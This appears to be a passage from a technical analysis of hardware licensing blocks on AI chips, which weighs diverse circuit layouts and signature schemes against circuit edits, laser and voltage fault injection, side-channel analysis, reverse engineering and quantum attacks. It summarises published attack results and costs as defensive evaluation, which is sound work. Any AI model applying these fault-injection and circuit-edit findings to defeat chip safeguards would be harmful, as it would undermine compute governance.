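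Varying two copies of a circuit can even make them more likely to produce the same wrong output. In *On the Prediction of Hardware Security Properties of HLS Designs*, Koufopoulou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) used high-level synthesis to build 1,022 versions of a pair of copies of an AES cipher component, with randomly chosen settings for each copy. They simulated flipping one bit in each copy and counted how often both gave the same wrong output, which a comparison would not catch. This happened in 0.02% of cases with two plain copies, 0.0015% with the best varied pair and 0.3% with the worst.

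In the bad pairs, the random settings had changed matching parts of both copies in the same or a similar way. In the best pair, most of the changes of one type were in only one copy. The software also tended to merge the two copies into one circuit and use it twice, until the researchers added an instruction to prevent this. Different settings do not guarantee a useful difference, so a chip maker would have to examine the finished pair of circuits.

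Such examination is slow. Koufopoulou and colleagues needed almost 92 hours to simulate their 1,022 pairs of a very small component. They then used the results to train a neural network, which can estimate the error rate of a new pair in about four milliseconds. However, it overestimated the rate for the plain copies fivefold.

### ResiLogic

*ResiLogic* (Sheikh, Shoker and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to Petrie's suggestion. It assumes that the chip's designer is honest but that the factory and the suppliers of components and tools may not be. It considers two kinds of attack, separately and together. In a "distribution attack", someone plants a flaw in a component, and the flaw turns up wherever the designer uses that component. In a "zonal attack", a disturbance such as a laser or an electromagnetic field hits one area of the chip.

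The researchers generate variants by writing a circuit as equations in AND, OR and NOT and applying rewriting rules that preserve its behavior. One rule replaces "a and (b or c)" with "(a and b) or (a and c)". Another, De Morgan's law, replaces "not (a and b)" with "(not a) or (not b)", the kind of step that turns the OR version of the switch into the NOR version. A data structure called an e-graph compactly stores all the equivalent forms while the software keeps applying rules, ideally until no new forms appear. The software then extracts versions that differ in structure, and a fault simulator identifies those in which fewer faults affect the output.

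Sheikh and colleagues tried the rules on six benchmark circuits, including two multipliers. The new structure alone did not make the circuits much less likely to fail, and the variants of three circuits took up noticeably more area.

The main experiment combines variation with replication. The ordinary method, triple modular redundancy, runs three identical copies of a circuit and takes the majority answer. Sheikh and colleagues built 16-bit adders from chains of four 4-bit modules and chose the modules from a set of ten that do the same job with 20 to 37 gates. An adder could use one module four times or several different ones, and its replicas could use the same modules or others. They injected stuck-at faults, applied 100,000 random inputs, and counted a common-mode failure when all replicas gave the same wrong answer. (The ten modules come from an earlier project on evolving circuits,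 so the experiment does not test the rewriting rules.)

The planted flaw was the same fault at the same place in every module that the replicas had in common. Triple redundancy failed with a probability of about 0.7, no better than a single adder, because all three copies had the flaw. With varied modules, the probability fell to between 0.6 and slightly below 0.1, depending on the arrangement. Varying the modules across replicas helped more than varying them within an adder. Two replicas that shared a module failed together less often when it handled different bits of the sum in each.

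These figures depend on the simulation's assumption that a flaw belongs to one module, so replicas with no module in common cannot share a flaw. That is a reasonable model of a bad component from one supplier, but the experiment does not model an error in a security block's RTL design.

The results for zonal attacks depended on the direction of the zone. When the disturbance covered one whole replica, the majority vote corrected every error, while an adder without replicas failed almost 90% of the time. When it covered one module in every replica, replication did not help because the voter had no undisturbed copies. Only the differences between the modules' gates affected the outcome. On a chip with security blocks, the equivalent of this second case would be a disturbance that reaches every variant at once.

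Sheikh and colleagues report an area of 1,350, in the paper's units, for the fully varied circuit and 1,351 for the ordinary one. The varied circuit used practically the same power and had about 5% more delay. The areas are odd, though, because modules in the most fault-resistant group average about ten more gates than those in the least resistant group. A single adder of four modules should therefore grow by about 40 gates, but the reported totals for the complete replicated circuits differ by only 10. The synthesis software may have removed much of the redundancy before anyone measured the area, in which case it may have removed some of the diversity too.

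Another example in the same paper shows that this can happen. In the original circuit of seven gates, every possible stuck-at fault could cause a wrong output. The rewriting rules produced a larger equivalent, which normal synthesis reduced to 16 gates by deleting unnecessary ones. The share of harmful faults was then 84%. When Sheikh and colleagues marked the extra gates so that the software would keep them, the circuit had 25 gates and the share fell to 74%. In larger circuits, protecting all the extra gates made the area too large for practical use.

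The lower percentage may not make a lock more secure. The protected circuit has about 18 places where a fault does harm (74% of 25), while the original circuit had only seven gates in total. A larger share of harmless gates helps against random faults, but an attacker who can choose where to aim needs only one harmful place.

The adder experiment was a simulation with wires stuck at 0 or 1. Real disturbances can also delay a signal or briefly flip a stored bit. The experiment also used a voter to compare the replicas' answers, so replicas that failed in different ways would reveal the fault. Nothing in Petrie's design compares the decisions of separate security blocks, so differences in how two blocks fail don't help if both open. On the other hand, a block that fails shut still stops an attacker, while the adder experiment treats all wrong answers alike. The drop from 0.7 to 0.1 is good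 evidence that varied circuits share fewer failures, but it is not an estimate of how many blocks an attacker could open.

### Several variants inside one circuit

A single block can contain several variants. In *N-Variant IC Design* (2008), Alkabani and Koushanfar put many versions of a state machine into one circuit. A state machine is control logic that moves between a fixed number of states, much as a security block moves between waiting for a license, checking it and running. The state machine stores its current state in flip-flops, which are one-bit memory cells.

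In their experiments, Alkabani and Koushanfar gave each bit of the state two or four flip-flops instead of one. A selection key determines which flip-flop holds the real value, and the others hold dummy values. With two flip-flops per bit, a state machine with nine bits has 2⁹, or 512, variants. The scheme made one such circuit, which controls a step in video compression, 6% larger in area and 15.5% slower.

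Using two flip-flops per bit increased the area of ten of the 12 benchmark circuits by about 7% on average. The other two happened to shrink by almost 40% when the software rebuilt them, so the overall average, a 0.65% reduction, is misleading. Delay increased by about 10% on average across all 12 circuits. Control logic is such a small part of most chips that Alkabani and Koushanfar consider only the delay important.

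The variants are more alike than their number suggests. In the experiments, all 512 use the same logic gates to compute the next state and differ only in where they store it. If a flip-flop fails, the key can select a variant that doesn't use it, but a fault in the shared gates or an error in the original state machine affects every variant.

A more basic difference is that only one variant is active at a time, while separate security blocks all work at once. An attacker who can change the key needs to find only one weak variant, so adding variants could make the circuit easier to break. With separate blocks, one weak variant is not enough. Alkabani and Koushanfar's method is better suited to making chips differ from each other. A manufacturer could give each customer's chips a different key, and an attack that relies on one variant might then fail on another customer's chips.

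They also see a use in licensing. When a license runs out, the chip would do nothing until the rights owner loads a new working variant. They warn that an attacker might reset the usage counter, and suggest starting it from a scrambled value so that a reset does not restore the full allowance. Petrie's blocks avoid the problem because a reset leaves them with an allowance of zero.

If someone finds a weakness in one variant of an N-variant circuit, the manufacturer can select another, provided the weakness is not in the part the variants share. Petrie's fixed blocks do not allow this.

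## What a different layout does against physical attack

To attack a block physically, an attacker has to learn which signal to disturb, where it runs on the silicon and when the block uses it. A new layout changes where the signal runs and usually shifts its timing by a fraction of a nanosecond.

All chips of one model come from the same masks, the stencils a factory uses to print circuits on silicon. The blocks on a chip can therefore have different layouts, but every chip has the same set of them. An attacker can take one chip apart, map every layout, and use the map on all the others.

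| Attack | Reusable on an identical copy | Obsolete with a new layout | Still useful with a new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit edit | Position and depth of every cut | Positions, depths and the wires to avoid | Choice of signal, equipment and skill |
| Laser fault injection | Aiming point and moment | Aiming point | Method and clock cycle |
| Voltage or clock disturbance | Strength and moment | Exact strength, if the timing differs enough | Clock cycle |
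| Side-channel measurement | Statistical model of the circuit's power use | Probably much of the model | Methods that need no such model |
| Imaging | Complete map of the block | The map | Understanding of the design and the look of each gate |

Most of these entries follow from how the attacks work. Hardware experiments support some of them, but none has compared the same attack across several fixed layouts of a security block.

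### Circuit edit

In a circuit edit, an operator uses a focused ion beam to cut or add wires on a finished chip. Chip makers do this to test a correction before they pay for new masks. According to EAG (2020), a laboratory company, the operator finds the right spot with a navigation system linked to design software. Someone who bought or stole a chip would not normally have its design files and would have to map it from images. But the nation state in Petrie's threat model may have helped to design the chip. If it has the files for every layout, the differences between them will hardly slow it down.

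Suppose an attacker wants to reach the wire that signals whether the left-or-right switch has any allowance remaining. In an identical copy, the wire lies at the same depth under the same neighbors. In a new layout, it may run on a different metal layer, beneath wires that the chip needs, so the attacker has to plan another way down. The new route may be harder or easier than the old one, so varying layouts at random will leave some blocks more exposed than the original.

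The designer can avoid this by protecting the important wires in every layout. Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025) do this with ordinary placement and routing software in *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*. Their scripts move sensitive wires to lower metal layers and widen ordinary wires above them, with negligible effect on area, power or speed. They measured how much of the sensitive wiring and gates remained exposed in 12 benchmark circuits built with a 45-nanometer (nm) cell library, but did not attack a real chip. The upper wires also don't protect against attacks through the back of the chip, where the transistors are.

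Petrie also suggests redundancy inside each block, such as several usage counters, so that one edit is not enough to open it. The attacker would then have to make extra cuts in every block on every chip, whereas a new layout only requires extra planning, which the attacker does once.

### Ion beams and small features

Petrie writes that common editing tools, such as gallium-ion beams, are too coarse for current AI chips, such as those made on processes below 7 nm. Petrie cites *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, 2016), a conference paper by engineers from Intel and Fibics on the limitations of focused ion beams at the 14 nm process node. That node, or generation of manufacturing technology, is at least two generations older than the chips Petrie has in mind. Chip features have become smaller since then, which favors Petrie's argument, but the tools have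 changed too.

Other work from Intel supports the claim about gallium. Livengood and Tan (2014), in *Circuit Edit Nanomachining Study using Ne+ & He+ Focused Ion Beam*, wrote that chip features had shrunk 36-fold, from 500 to 14 nm, in the 20-odd years that engineers had been editing circuits, while the editing technology had scaled only about sixfold. Ali, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *He+ and Ne+ Ion Beam Resolution Dependency on Beam Energy*, found it "highly challenging" to meet all the needs of circuit editing with gallium.

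Other ion beams may overcome gallium's limits, though. In the same year as the 14 nm paper, Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh (2016) wrote in *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit* that newer, much finer beams might revive circuit editing. *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*, by Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues, describes Intel's later test of one such beam with the company zeroK NanoTech. It confirms that circuit editing had been losing critical capabilities on Intel's 10 nm and 7 nm processes. Cuts were less precise, images were coarser, and the signal that tells the operator when to stop cutting was harder to read. The team then made the first successful edits with a cesium ion beam, on 10 nm Intel processors. The new ion source was fitted to an older machine, so a laboratory may not need to replace all its equipment.

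Node names are product labels, and Intel's 10 nm process packs transistors about as densely as its competitors' 7 nm processes, so the cesium edits were close to the boundary Petrie names. They make it unwise to assume that a 4 nm AI chip can't be edited, although they don't show that it can. Tool makers expect the demand to continue. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* promotes a new editing system alongside a discussion of the next generation of transistors, but it is a sales page and therefore weak evidence of what the system can do.

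An operator also doesn't have to work at the scale of a transistor. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* (2011) projected that the smallest hole for an edit on an 11 nm chip would be a little under 40 nm wide, more than three times the number in the node's name, though the beam would have to be about 1 nm wide. The operator needs to reach one wire without ruining its neighbors, and whether that is possible depends on the layout as well as the node.

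Petrie's claim is reasonable for a covert project that has to use common equipment. We don't know how much small features would hinder a nation state with the newest tools. Requiring an attacker to make many edits is a more dependable defense on any node.

### Laser fault injection

A laser pulse can flip a stored bit or briefly make a gate give the wrong output, but the attacker has to hit the right place at the right moment.

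Selmke, Heyszl and Sigl (2016), in *Attack on DFA protected AES by Simultaneous Laser Fault Injections*, tested this on a circuit with two redundant copies of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. The circuit ran on a 45 nm field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can load with different circuits. If the copies produced different results, the circuit scrambled its output so that an attacker could learn nothing from the error. The researchers therefore fired two lasers at once to cause the same error in both copies.

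The 80,000 attempts produced 229 usable faults, about one in 350. Another 21,845 caused unusable faults. The attack needed only one usable fault, which took about five minutes to get.

Finding the targets took more work. The researchers first loaded a special test circuit to locate individual flip-flops. They scanned areas of 60 by 30 micrometers in steps of 0.2 micrometers, with two shots at each position. Each area took 90,000 shots, about 250 times as many as one usable fault needed. Each new layout would need a new scan. The factor of 250 probably overstates the work, since a coarser scan might have been good enough. But nobody can load a test circuit into a finished AI chip, so locating the flip-flops there would take other methods.

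Selmke and colleagues think the attack is feasible without the test circuit. An attacker could find the two AES copies by measuring where the chip is active, and then find the registers by reverse engineering. An attacker who knew where the registers were, but not which flip-flop in one copy matched a given one in the other, would have only 128 combinations to try. Trying them all at five minutes each would take less than 11 hours.

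They suggest making the attack harder by scrambling the positions of the flip-flops or giving the two copies different timing. To prevent it from working on the registers at all, they propose storing the data in one copy in a mathematically transformed form, so that the same physical fault has a different effect there. Scrambling the positions changes the layout, while the transformation changes the logic. They did not test any of these measures or compare different layouts in their experiment.

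Double attacks also work outside FPGAs. In *Dual laser fault injection*, Koukoulis (2016) aimed two lasers at a commercial 90 nm microcontroller, one to disable a security function and the other to disturb its AES encryption.

Lasers are a poor way to unlock chips in bulk, even if every block has the same layout. Petrie's blocks do not compare results, so an attacker could attack them one at a time, but at five minutes per block, the billion-dollar project's 100 million blocks would take about 950 years of laser time. This is only a rough comparison, because the five minutes come from a different circuit and a different goal. The effect would also be temporary, because a block that wrongly accepts one license still stops when the added allowance runs out.

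The laser spot in the AES experiment was 4 micrometers wide. A spot that size covers many more gates on a newer chip, which may make precise faults harder to cause. *Large Laser Spots and Fault Sensitivity Analysis* (2016) describes an attack that does not need such precision. It relies on the critical path, the slowest route a signal takes through a circuit, which researchers had previously exploited only by disturbing the clock. Using an artificially large spot, the attack worked on part of the AES circuit in a microcontroller, and the paper concludes that the newest process nodes offer no built-in protection. Moving a gate by a micrometer or two would do little against a spot that wide, so the new layout would have to change how long the signals take.

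### Voltage and clock disturbance

A chip's clock ticks at regular intervals, and at each tick the registers store whatever values have reached them. Gates slow down when the supply voltage falls, so a signal may arrive too late, causing the register to store a wrong value. An early clock tick has the same effect. Since all blocks share the power supply, and large groups of them may share a clock, an attacker can disturb many blocks without knowing where any of them are.

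A new layout helps only through its timing. Suppose the clock ticks every nanosecond, and the result of the license check arrives after 0.80 nanoseconds in one layout and 0.90 in another. A voltage drop that slows all gates by 15% delays the results to 0.92 and 1.035 nanoseconds, so only the second layout fails. If the gates slow down by 30%, the results arrive after 1.04 and 1.17 nanoseconds, and both layouts fail. (These delays are made up, and a block that fails may stay shut instead of opening.)

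The different timing therefore protects one layout from mild disturbances but not from strong ones. The attacker is somewhat limited in how strong a disturbance to use, because a stronger one is more likely to crash the logic the attacker wants to use. A designer could try to make the timing difference between the layouts large enough that any disturbance that opens both would also crash the rest of the chip.

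Design software tends to keep this gap small because every layout has to meet the same clock. In *Side-Channel Power Resistance for Encryption Algorithms Using Implementation Diversity*, Bow, Bete and colleagues (2020) simulated eight netlists of an S-box, the part of AES that replaces one byte with another. The delay for a particular change of input could differ by nanoseconds between netlists, but the eight average delays were all within 1.2 nanoseconds of each other, which the researchers attribute to the clock limit. These netlists used different gates, so layouts of a single netlist, which differ only in their wires and a few timing repairs, would probably be more alike. Similarly, in Alcaide i Portet's simulated adders, the pairs with the most similar gates kept failing in the same way down to lower voltages.

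The attacker must also choose the right clock cycle, and the RTL design determines when the block makes its check. A block that checks its license 50,000 cycles after receiving it does so in every layout. Petrie's random delays before critical checks address this directly. Petrie also suggests glitch detectors that reset the usage counter when they detect a disturbance. Both measures work with a single layout, and against a chip-wide disturbance they should protect better than several layouts with nearly the same timing.

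### Side-channel measurement

A circuit's power use depends slightly on the data it processes, and an attacker who records the power use often enough may be able to work out a secret key. Petrie's main block has no secret key, but power measurements could still help an attacker decide when to inject a fault. A block that stores a secret would be a more rewarding target. The available experiments are on AES, which Petrie proposes for one variant that stores a secret.

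In a profiled attack, the attacker first studies a copy of the target device on which they can set the key. They record how power use changes with each part of the key and build a statistical model. With this model, a single measurement of the real target is sometimes enough to recover the key. Barenghi, Fornaciari and colleagues point out in *Scramble Suit* that the method depends on the copy and the target behaving alike. Random manufacturing differences make the match less exact, but earlier researchers overcame this for a 65 nm AES circuit by combining measurements from several chips.

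Barenghi and colleagues deliberately increased the difference between chips. They fed the AES circuit the output of a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations and so differ from chip to chip. A model built on one device then predicted each key bit of another with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

A new layout would probably spoil such a model as well, since the length and position of wires affect power use, but Barenghi and colleagues kept the layout the same. Their method also gives every chip its own behavior, whereas a chip with five layouts would have thousands of blocks of each layout. An attacker would need five models instead of one, and these would work on every chip of that type. Barenghi and colleagues note that their method doesn't prevent an attacker from building a model on the target itself, or from using an attack that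 doesn't need a model built on a copy.

Correlation power analysis is an attack of this second kind. For each possible value of a key byte, the attacker calculates how many 1s the S-box would output for a series of known inputs. This calculation doesn't depend on where the gates are. The attacker then compares the results with the measured power use, and the value whose numbers match best is probably correct.

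Bow and colleagues used this attack on 12 fixed versions of an AES circuit in an FPGA. Each version had 16 S-boxes with different designs, eight from different cell libraries and eight with extra delays. Three basic versions arranged the S-boxes in different orders, and nine more added one of three clock-delay circuits. The experiment thus varied gates, positions and timing together. For each version, the researchers recorded the power use for 30,000 inputs, averaging 16 measurements for each input.

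The three basic versions were all easy to break, and their resistance was very similar. In the strongest of them, recovering one key byte took about 4,000 averaged records, and recovering another took fewer than 1,000. The clock delays alone protected the first byte against all 30,000 records, but not the second.

Bow and colleagues then imitated a circuit that keeps changing by mixing records from all 12 versions. Most key bytes took more than 262,144 records to find, and two remained hidden even after 360,000. The researchers call this an improvement of more than two orders of magnitude over a fixed circuit, but that compares typical bytes in the mixture with the easiest ones in a fixed version. The improvement is about 65-fold over the byte that took 4,000 records. The researchers could not explain why one byte became easier to find as they added more versions to the mixture.

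Only a circuit that switches versions faster than an attacker can collect enough records from any one of them would get this improvement. Bow and colleagues planned such a circuit but did not run it in this experiment. A security block on an AI chip can't switch versions, so an attacker who can measure a single block always measures the same one. Power measurements of the whole chip would mix thousands of blocks together whether or not their layouts differed.

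Hettwer, Petersen and colleagues, in *Securing Cryptographic Circuits by Exploiting Implementation Diversity and Partial Reconfiguration on FPGAs*, came closer to varying the layout alone. They generated several layouts from one AES design and switched between them while the FPGA was running. Resistance to physical attack at least doubled. Bow and colleagues say that this approach stops encryption during each switch and needs more than 700 megabytes of storage, and that rearranging existing logic adds less variety than changing the gates. The two papers' results fit this last claim, but their experiments differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. The improvement Hettwer and colleagues found also depends on switching layouts, so it doesn't show how much a fixed layout would help.

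### Imaging for reverse engineering

To reverse-engineer a chip, a laboratory removes its layers one at a time and takes detailed images of each. It identifies the gates and wires in the images, reconstructs the netlist and works out what the circuit does. An attacker who has analyzed one block this way also understands every identical copy. The resulting map can also be used to aim a laser or an ion beam.

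A new layout makes the attacker trace the wires again, but much of the earlier work remains useful. If both layouts use the same cell library, each type of gate looks the same in both, so software that recognizes the gates in one will recognize them in the other. If the netlist is the same too, the attacker can use the connections between gates to match the new block's gates to the old one's, without working out their purpose again. A different library and a new netlist would remove these two shortcuts, but the attacker would still know the algorithm and what the block's registers are for.

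Imaging a whole chip also captures all its layouts at once. Extra layouts therefore give the attacker more to analyze, which software can partly automate, but the attacker doesn't have to destroy more chips. Auditors would have the same extra analysis to do.

Small features make imaging harder, but chip makers still have to look inside their newest chips to find out why some fail. Thermo Fisher's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* claims that probing chips electrically after removing some layers raises the success rate of such investigations from less than 5% to more than 90% on the most advanced processes. The company sells the equipment, so its figures may overstate the benefit. *Security Closure of Physical Layouts*, by Knechtel, Gopinath and colleagues, says that attackers' probing methods come from this kind of failure analysis and that researchers have demonstrated an optical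 one on 10 nm chips. It leaves open whether probing will still work below 5 nm, where transistors and wires are extremely small and tightly packed.

### How quickly attackers adapt

One objection is that a team able to break one layout will soon break the next, because it already has the equipment, knows the design and has learned from its mistakes.

*Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) gives an example of such adaptation. In 2020, a team at Ledger Donjon found that a single laser fault could expose a secret stored in one of Microchip's security chips. Microchip's newer model was supposed to be more secure, and an attacker had to get past two security tests during one command. The team did this with two laser faults. The new model differed in more than its layout, so adapting to a new layout alone might well be easier. But the example doesn't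 show how much time the earlier work saved, because no other team attacked the newer model from scratch.

In a direct test, two equally skilled teams would attack the same layout of a block, but only one team would have already broken a different layout of it. The difference in their times would measure how much work carries over from one layout to the other. Nobody is known to have published such a test. The closest figures are the shot counts from Selmke and colleagues, which suggest that finding the targets can take much longer than hitting them, at least the first time.

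Even without a measurement, it is possible to say when the extra work would matter. Let L be the number of layouts and a the cost of adapting an attack to each one. The earlier formula for the cost of unlocking n blocks then becomes

Total cost = F + a × L + c × n

where F is the cost of developing the attack and c the cost of using it on one block. If a is $100,000, five layouts cost the billion-dollar project $500,000, or 0.05% of its budget. If the chip repeats one processing core 100 times, and each core contains 100 blocks with different layouts, adapting to all of them costs $10 million, or 1%. To use up the whole budget, all 10,000 blocks on the chip would need their own layouts, and adapting to the last would have to cost as much as adapting to the first. (The $100,000 is an assumption. An attacker who automates the work could bring it down considerably.)

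A few extra layouts are therefore only a small obstacle to a well-funded project. They add the most work to circuit edits and laser attacks, which are already too expensive to repeat on 100 million blocks.

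## Using different signature algorithms

A forged license passes every block, whatever its layout, because a block's decision depends only on the license, the nonce and the public key. Some of the blocks have to check a different kind of signature to stop the forger.

### What a block computes

ECDSA, the algorithm in Petrie's main block, works with points on a curve. A rule for adding two points gives a third, and everyone uses the same starting point, G. The authorizer picks a secret number d as its private key and publishes the point Q = d × G, which is the sum of d copies of G. Computers can calculate Q from d quickly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to calculate d from Q on a large, well-chosen curve. Mathematicians call the problem of finding d from Q the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

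To license a block, the authorizer first uses a hash function, which scrambles data into a short string of fixed length, to turn the nonce into a number h. It then picks a second secret number k, which it must never use again, and calculates

r = horizontal coordinate of k × G

s = (h + r × d) / k

The pair (r, s) is the signature. (The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime number, so "division" always gives a whole number.) The block, which knows only G and Q, calculates

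R = (h / s) × G + (r / s) × Q

and accepts the license if the horizontal coordinate of R is r. Since Q is d × G, the sum equals ((h + r × d) / s) × G, which is k × G, so a genuine signature passes. This sum of two multiplications is the main work of verification, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *VLSI Implementation of Double-Base Scalar Multiplication on a Twisted Edwards Curve*, designed hardware specifically to speed it up.

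An attacker who works out d can sign exactly as the authorizer does, and those signatures open every block that holds Q. Giving each block a different key would not help much, because a method for getting d from one Q also works on the others. Petrie's public keys are also part of the masks, so every chip printed from the same masks has the same keys.

### Curves, lattices and hash functions

The alternatives differ in the problem a forger has to solve. NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen three signature schemes that should withstand quantum computers. *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA* (Tomasi, Schöffel et al., 2026) groups them into two families, those based on lattice problems (ML-DSA and FN-DSA) and those based on hash functions (SLH-DSA). NIST is still looking for more schemes that don't use lattices, so that users can switch if someone finds a weakness.

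In ML-DSA, the public key consists of a grid A and a list t = A × s₁ + s₂, where the secret lists s₁ and s₂ contain only small numbers. Without s₂, anyone could find s₁ with school algebra, but the small errors in s₂ make this extremely hard. The block checks that the signature's entries are small and fit A, t and a hash of the message. FN-DSA uses a different type of lattice and has smaller signatures.

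Hash-based schemes need only a hash function that nobody can run backward. Suppose the authorizer hashes a secret value 255 times and publishes the result. To sign the number 200, it reveals the value after 200 hashes, and anyone can check the signature by hashing that value 55 more times and comparing the result with the published one. An attacker could hash the revealed value once more to sign 201. To prevent this, the authorizer also signs a checksum that falls as the number rises, using a second chain of hashes, so the attacker would have to run that chain backward to forge a higher number.

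Each set of chains can safely sign only one message. LMS and XMSS, two older hash-based standards, use a tree to join many sets under one public key. The authorizer has to record which sets it has used, because using one twice can allow forgeries. The largest tree in the LMS standard can sign about 33.6 million messages. Petrie's assumptions imply 3.65 trillion licenses, which would require about 109,000 of these trees. One tree would have to sign the keys of the others, so each license would carry two signatures. SLH-DSA doesn't require a record of used sets and can sign 2⁶⁴ messages with one key, but its signatures are much larger.

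| Algorithm | Problem | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Published circuit (gate equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 163-bit binary curve | Elliptic curve | 42 | 42 | 8,958, speed given for point multiplication |
| ECDSA, 191-bit binary curve | Elliptic curve | 48 | 48 | 16,618 |
| ECDSA, 192-bit prime curve | Elliptic curve | 48 | 48 | 15,747 |
| ECDSA, 256-bit prime curve | Elliptic curve | 64 | 64 | About 1 million, built for speed |
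| ML-DSA-44 | Lattice | 1,312 | 2,420 | Not comparable |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattice | 1,952 | 3,309 | Not comparable |
| FN-DSA-512 | Lattice | 897 | 666 | Not comparable |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash function | 32 | 7,856 | Not comparable |
| LMS, tree of height 10 | Hash function | 56 | 1,452 | Not comparable |
| XMSS, tree of height 10 | Hash function | 68 | 2,500 | Not comparable |

A gate equivalent is the area of one simple NAND gate, which has four transistors. Post-quantum chips usually combine a processor with accelerators, and many can sign as well as verify, so it is hard to estimate the size of a verify-only circuit from their areas.

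Every scheme in the table hashes the message, so the families are not completely separate. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026), a hardware design for aircraft electronics, explains that ML-DSA does all its hashing with the SHAKE function. SLH-DSA has one version based on SHAKE and another based on the older SHA-2. A chip with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA blocks would do better with the SHA-2 version, because the two blocks would then use different hash functions.

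### The 9,000-gate circuit

*A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less Than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) describes the compact processor that Petrie's size estimate for a 163-bit curve is based on. The paper's speed figure is for one point multiplication, which is only part of checking a signature.

*Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (2011), by the same two engineers, compares the sizes of processors that only multiply points with those that verify ECDSA signatures. On a 191-bit binary curve, the point-multiplication processor has 9,301 gate equivalents and the verification processor has 16,618. On a 192-bit prime curve, the numbers are 11,579 and 15,747. Verification needs a longer program, more memory and a hash function. It also needs ordinary integer multiplication, which the binary-curve processor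 doesn't otherwise need.

If the 163-bit circuit grew in the same proportion as the related 191-bit circuit, it would have about 16,000 gate equivalents. Ten thousand blocks with verifiers of this size would have roughly 640 million transistors, or 0.8% of an H100 instead of Petrie's 0.5%.

These curves are also too small for a new product. The best ordinary attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, so the 163-bit curve provides about 80 bits of security (2⁸⁰ steps) and the 192-bit curve 96. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a NIST draft proposes deprecating even 112-bit public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. A 256-bit curve provides 128 bits of security, but its numbers are a third longer than the 192-bit curve's and need more memory. Wenger and Hutter's verifiers also use SHA-1, a hash function that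 NIST is retiring.

Speed matters far less than area, because a block checks only about two licenses a day and Wenger and Hutter's 192-bit verifier takes only 1.4 milliseconds (1.42 million clock cycles at a billion cycles per second). *Low-Latency ECDSA Signature Verification* (Knezevic, Nikov and Rombouts, 2014) describes a much faster engine for cars, which can check 27,000 signatures per second. The paper gives the engine's size as "1.034 kGE", but this almost certainly means 1,034 thousand gate equivalents, since the paper also writes 27,000 as "27.000". The engine is therefore about 65 times the size of the 192-bit verifier.

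### Could a post-quantum verifier fit?

A verifier's memory may take up more space than its logic. Tomasi and colleagues built a 22 nm chip for Mirath, a signature scheme that uses neither lattices nor elliptic curves. They cut its memory needs by about 90%, but verification still required 32 kilobytes for data, compared with 348 bytes for Wenger and Hutter's 192-bit verifier.

ML-DSA verification needs less than signing does, because it has no loops of unpredictable length and handles no secrets. But it works with polynomials, which are lists of 256 numbers of 23 bits each, so each polynomial takes up 736 bytes. A circuit designed to use very little memory could perhaps store only two at a time. If memory takes about as much area per bit as in Wenger and Hutter's designs, two polynomials would occupy 12,000 to 17,000 gate equivalents. With hashing, arithmetic and control, the whole verifier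 might take 25,000 to 35,000 gate equivalents, about twice the size of the small ECDSA verifiers.

This estimate assumes that the block doesn't store the signature. It would instead have to receive parts of the signature several times from the untrusted circuit that delivers licenses, and check that the bytes were the same each time. Storing the signature would add roughly 17,000 gate equivalents.

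Hash-based verification looks easier to fit. The block can process the signature as it arrives, one chain at a time, using each part only once. Peter Pessl and Michael Hutter showed in *Pushing the Limits of SHA-3 Hardware Implementations to Fit on RFID* (2013) that the function behind SHAKE fits in 5,522 gate equivalents, including its memory. With a second working memory and some control logic, a verifier might need around 10,000 gate equivalents, which would be smaller than the ECDSA verifiers.

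Nobody has built these minimal verifiers for a security block, and finished designs are usually larger than such estimates. Still, 10,000 ML-DSA blocks of 35,000 gate equivalents each would have only 1.4 billion transistors, or 1.75% of an H100's total. The larger signatures are probably a bigger burden than the extra transistors, because they multiply the license traffic.

### Why two curves are little better than one

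In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves discrete logarithms. It works on every elliptic curve in use, so if a chip had ECDSA blocks on two curves, the same quantum computer could find the private keys for both. A closely related algorithm breaks RSA, the other widely used type of signature.

Researchers measure such an attack by how many logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive basic operation) it needs. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates are enough to break secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses. On superconducting hardware, the attack would take minutes and need fewer than half a million physical qubits, almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The team, mostly from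 Google, kept its circuits secret and published a mathematical proof that they exist.

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) soon followed with open designs that achieve results similar to Google's. Long and colleagues then ran a public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved the circuit for adding two points, the step of the attack that takes the most computation. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates. By July 2026 the contestants had cut this score by 86%, to less than half of Google's. The comparison is loose, because the contest circuit receives one of the points in a simpler form than the full attack requires.

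The newest estimate, from November 2026, is in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from a published design that needs 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates in a single run, and splits the attack into 102 runs of 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates each. This takes almost nine times as much work in total as three attempts with the original design, but a less reliable machine could do it, because a quantum computer has to keep errors under control only until a run ends. In 2017, the standard estimate was 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion gates (*Quantum Horizon*, 2026). The original design uses nearly 6,000 times fewer gates than that, without any change in hardware.

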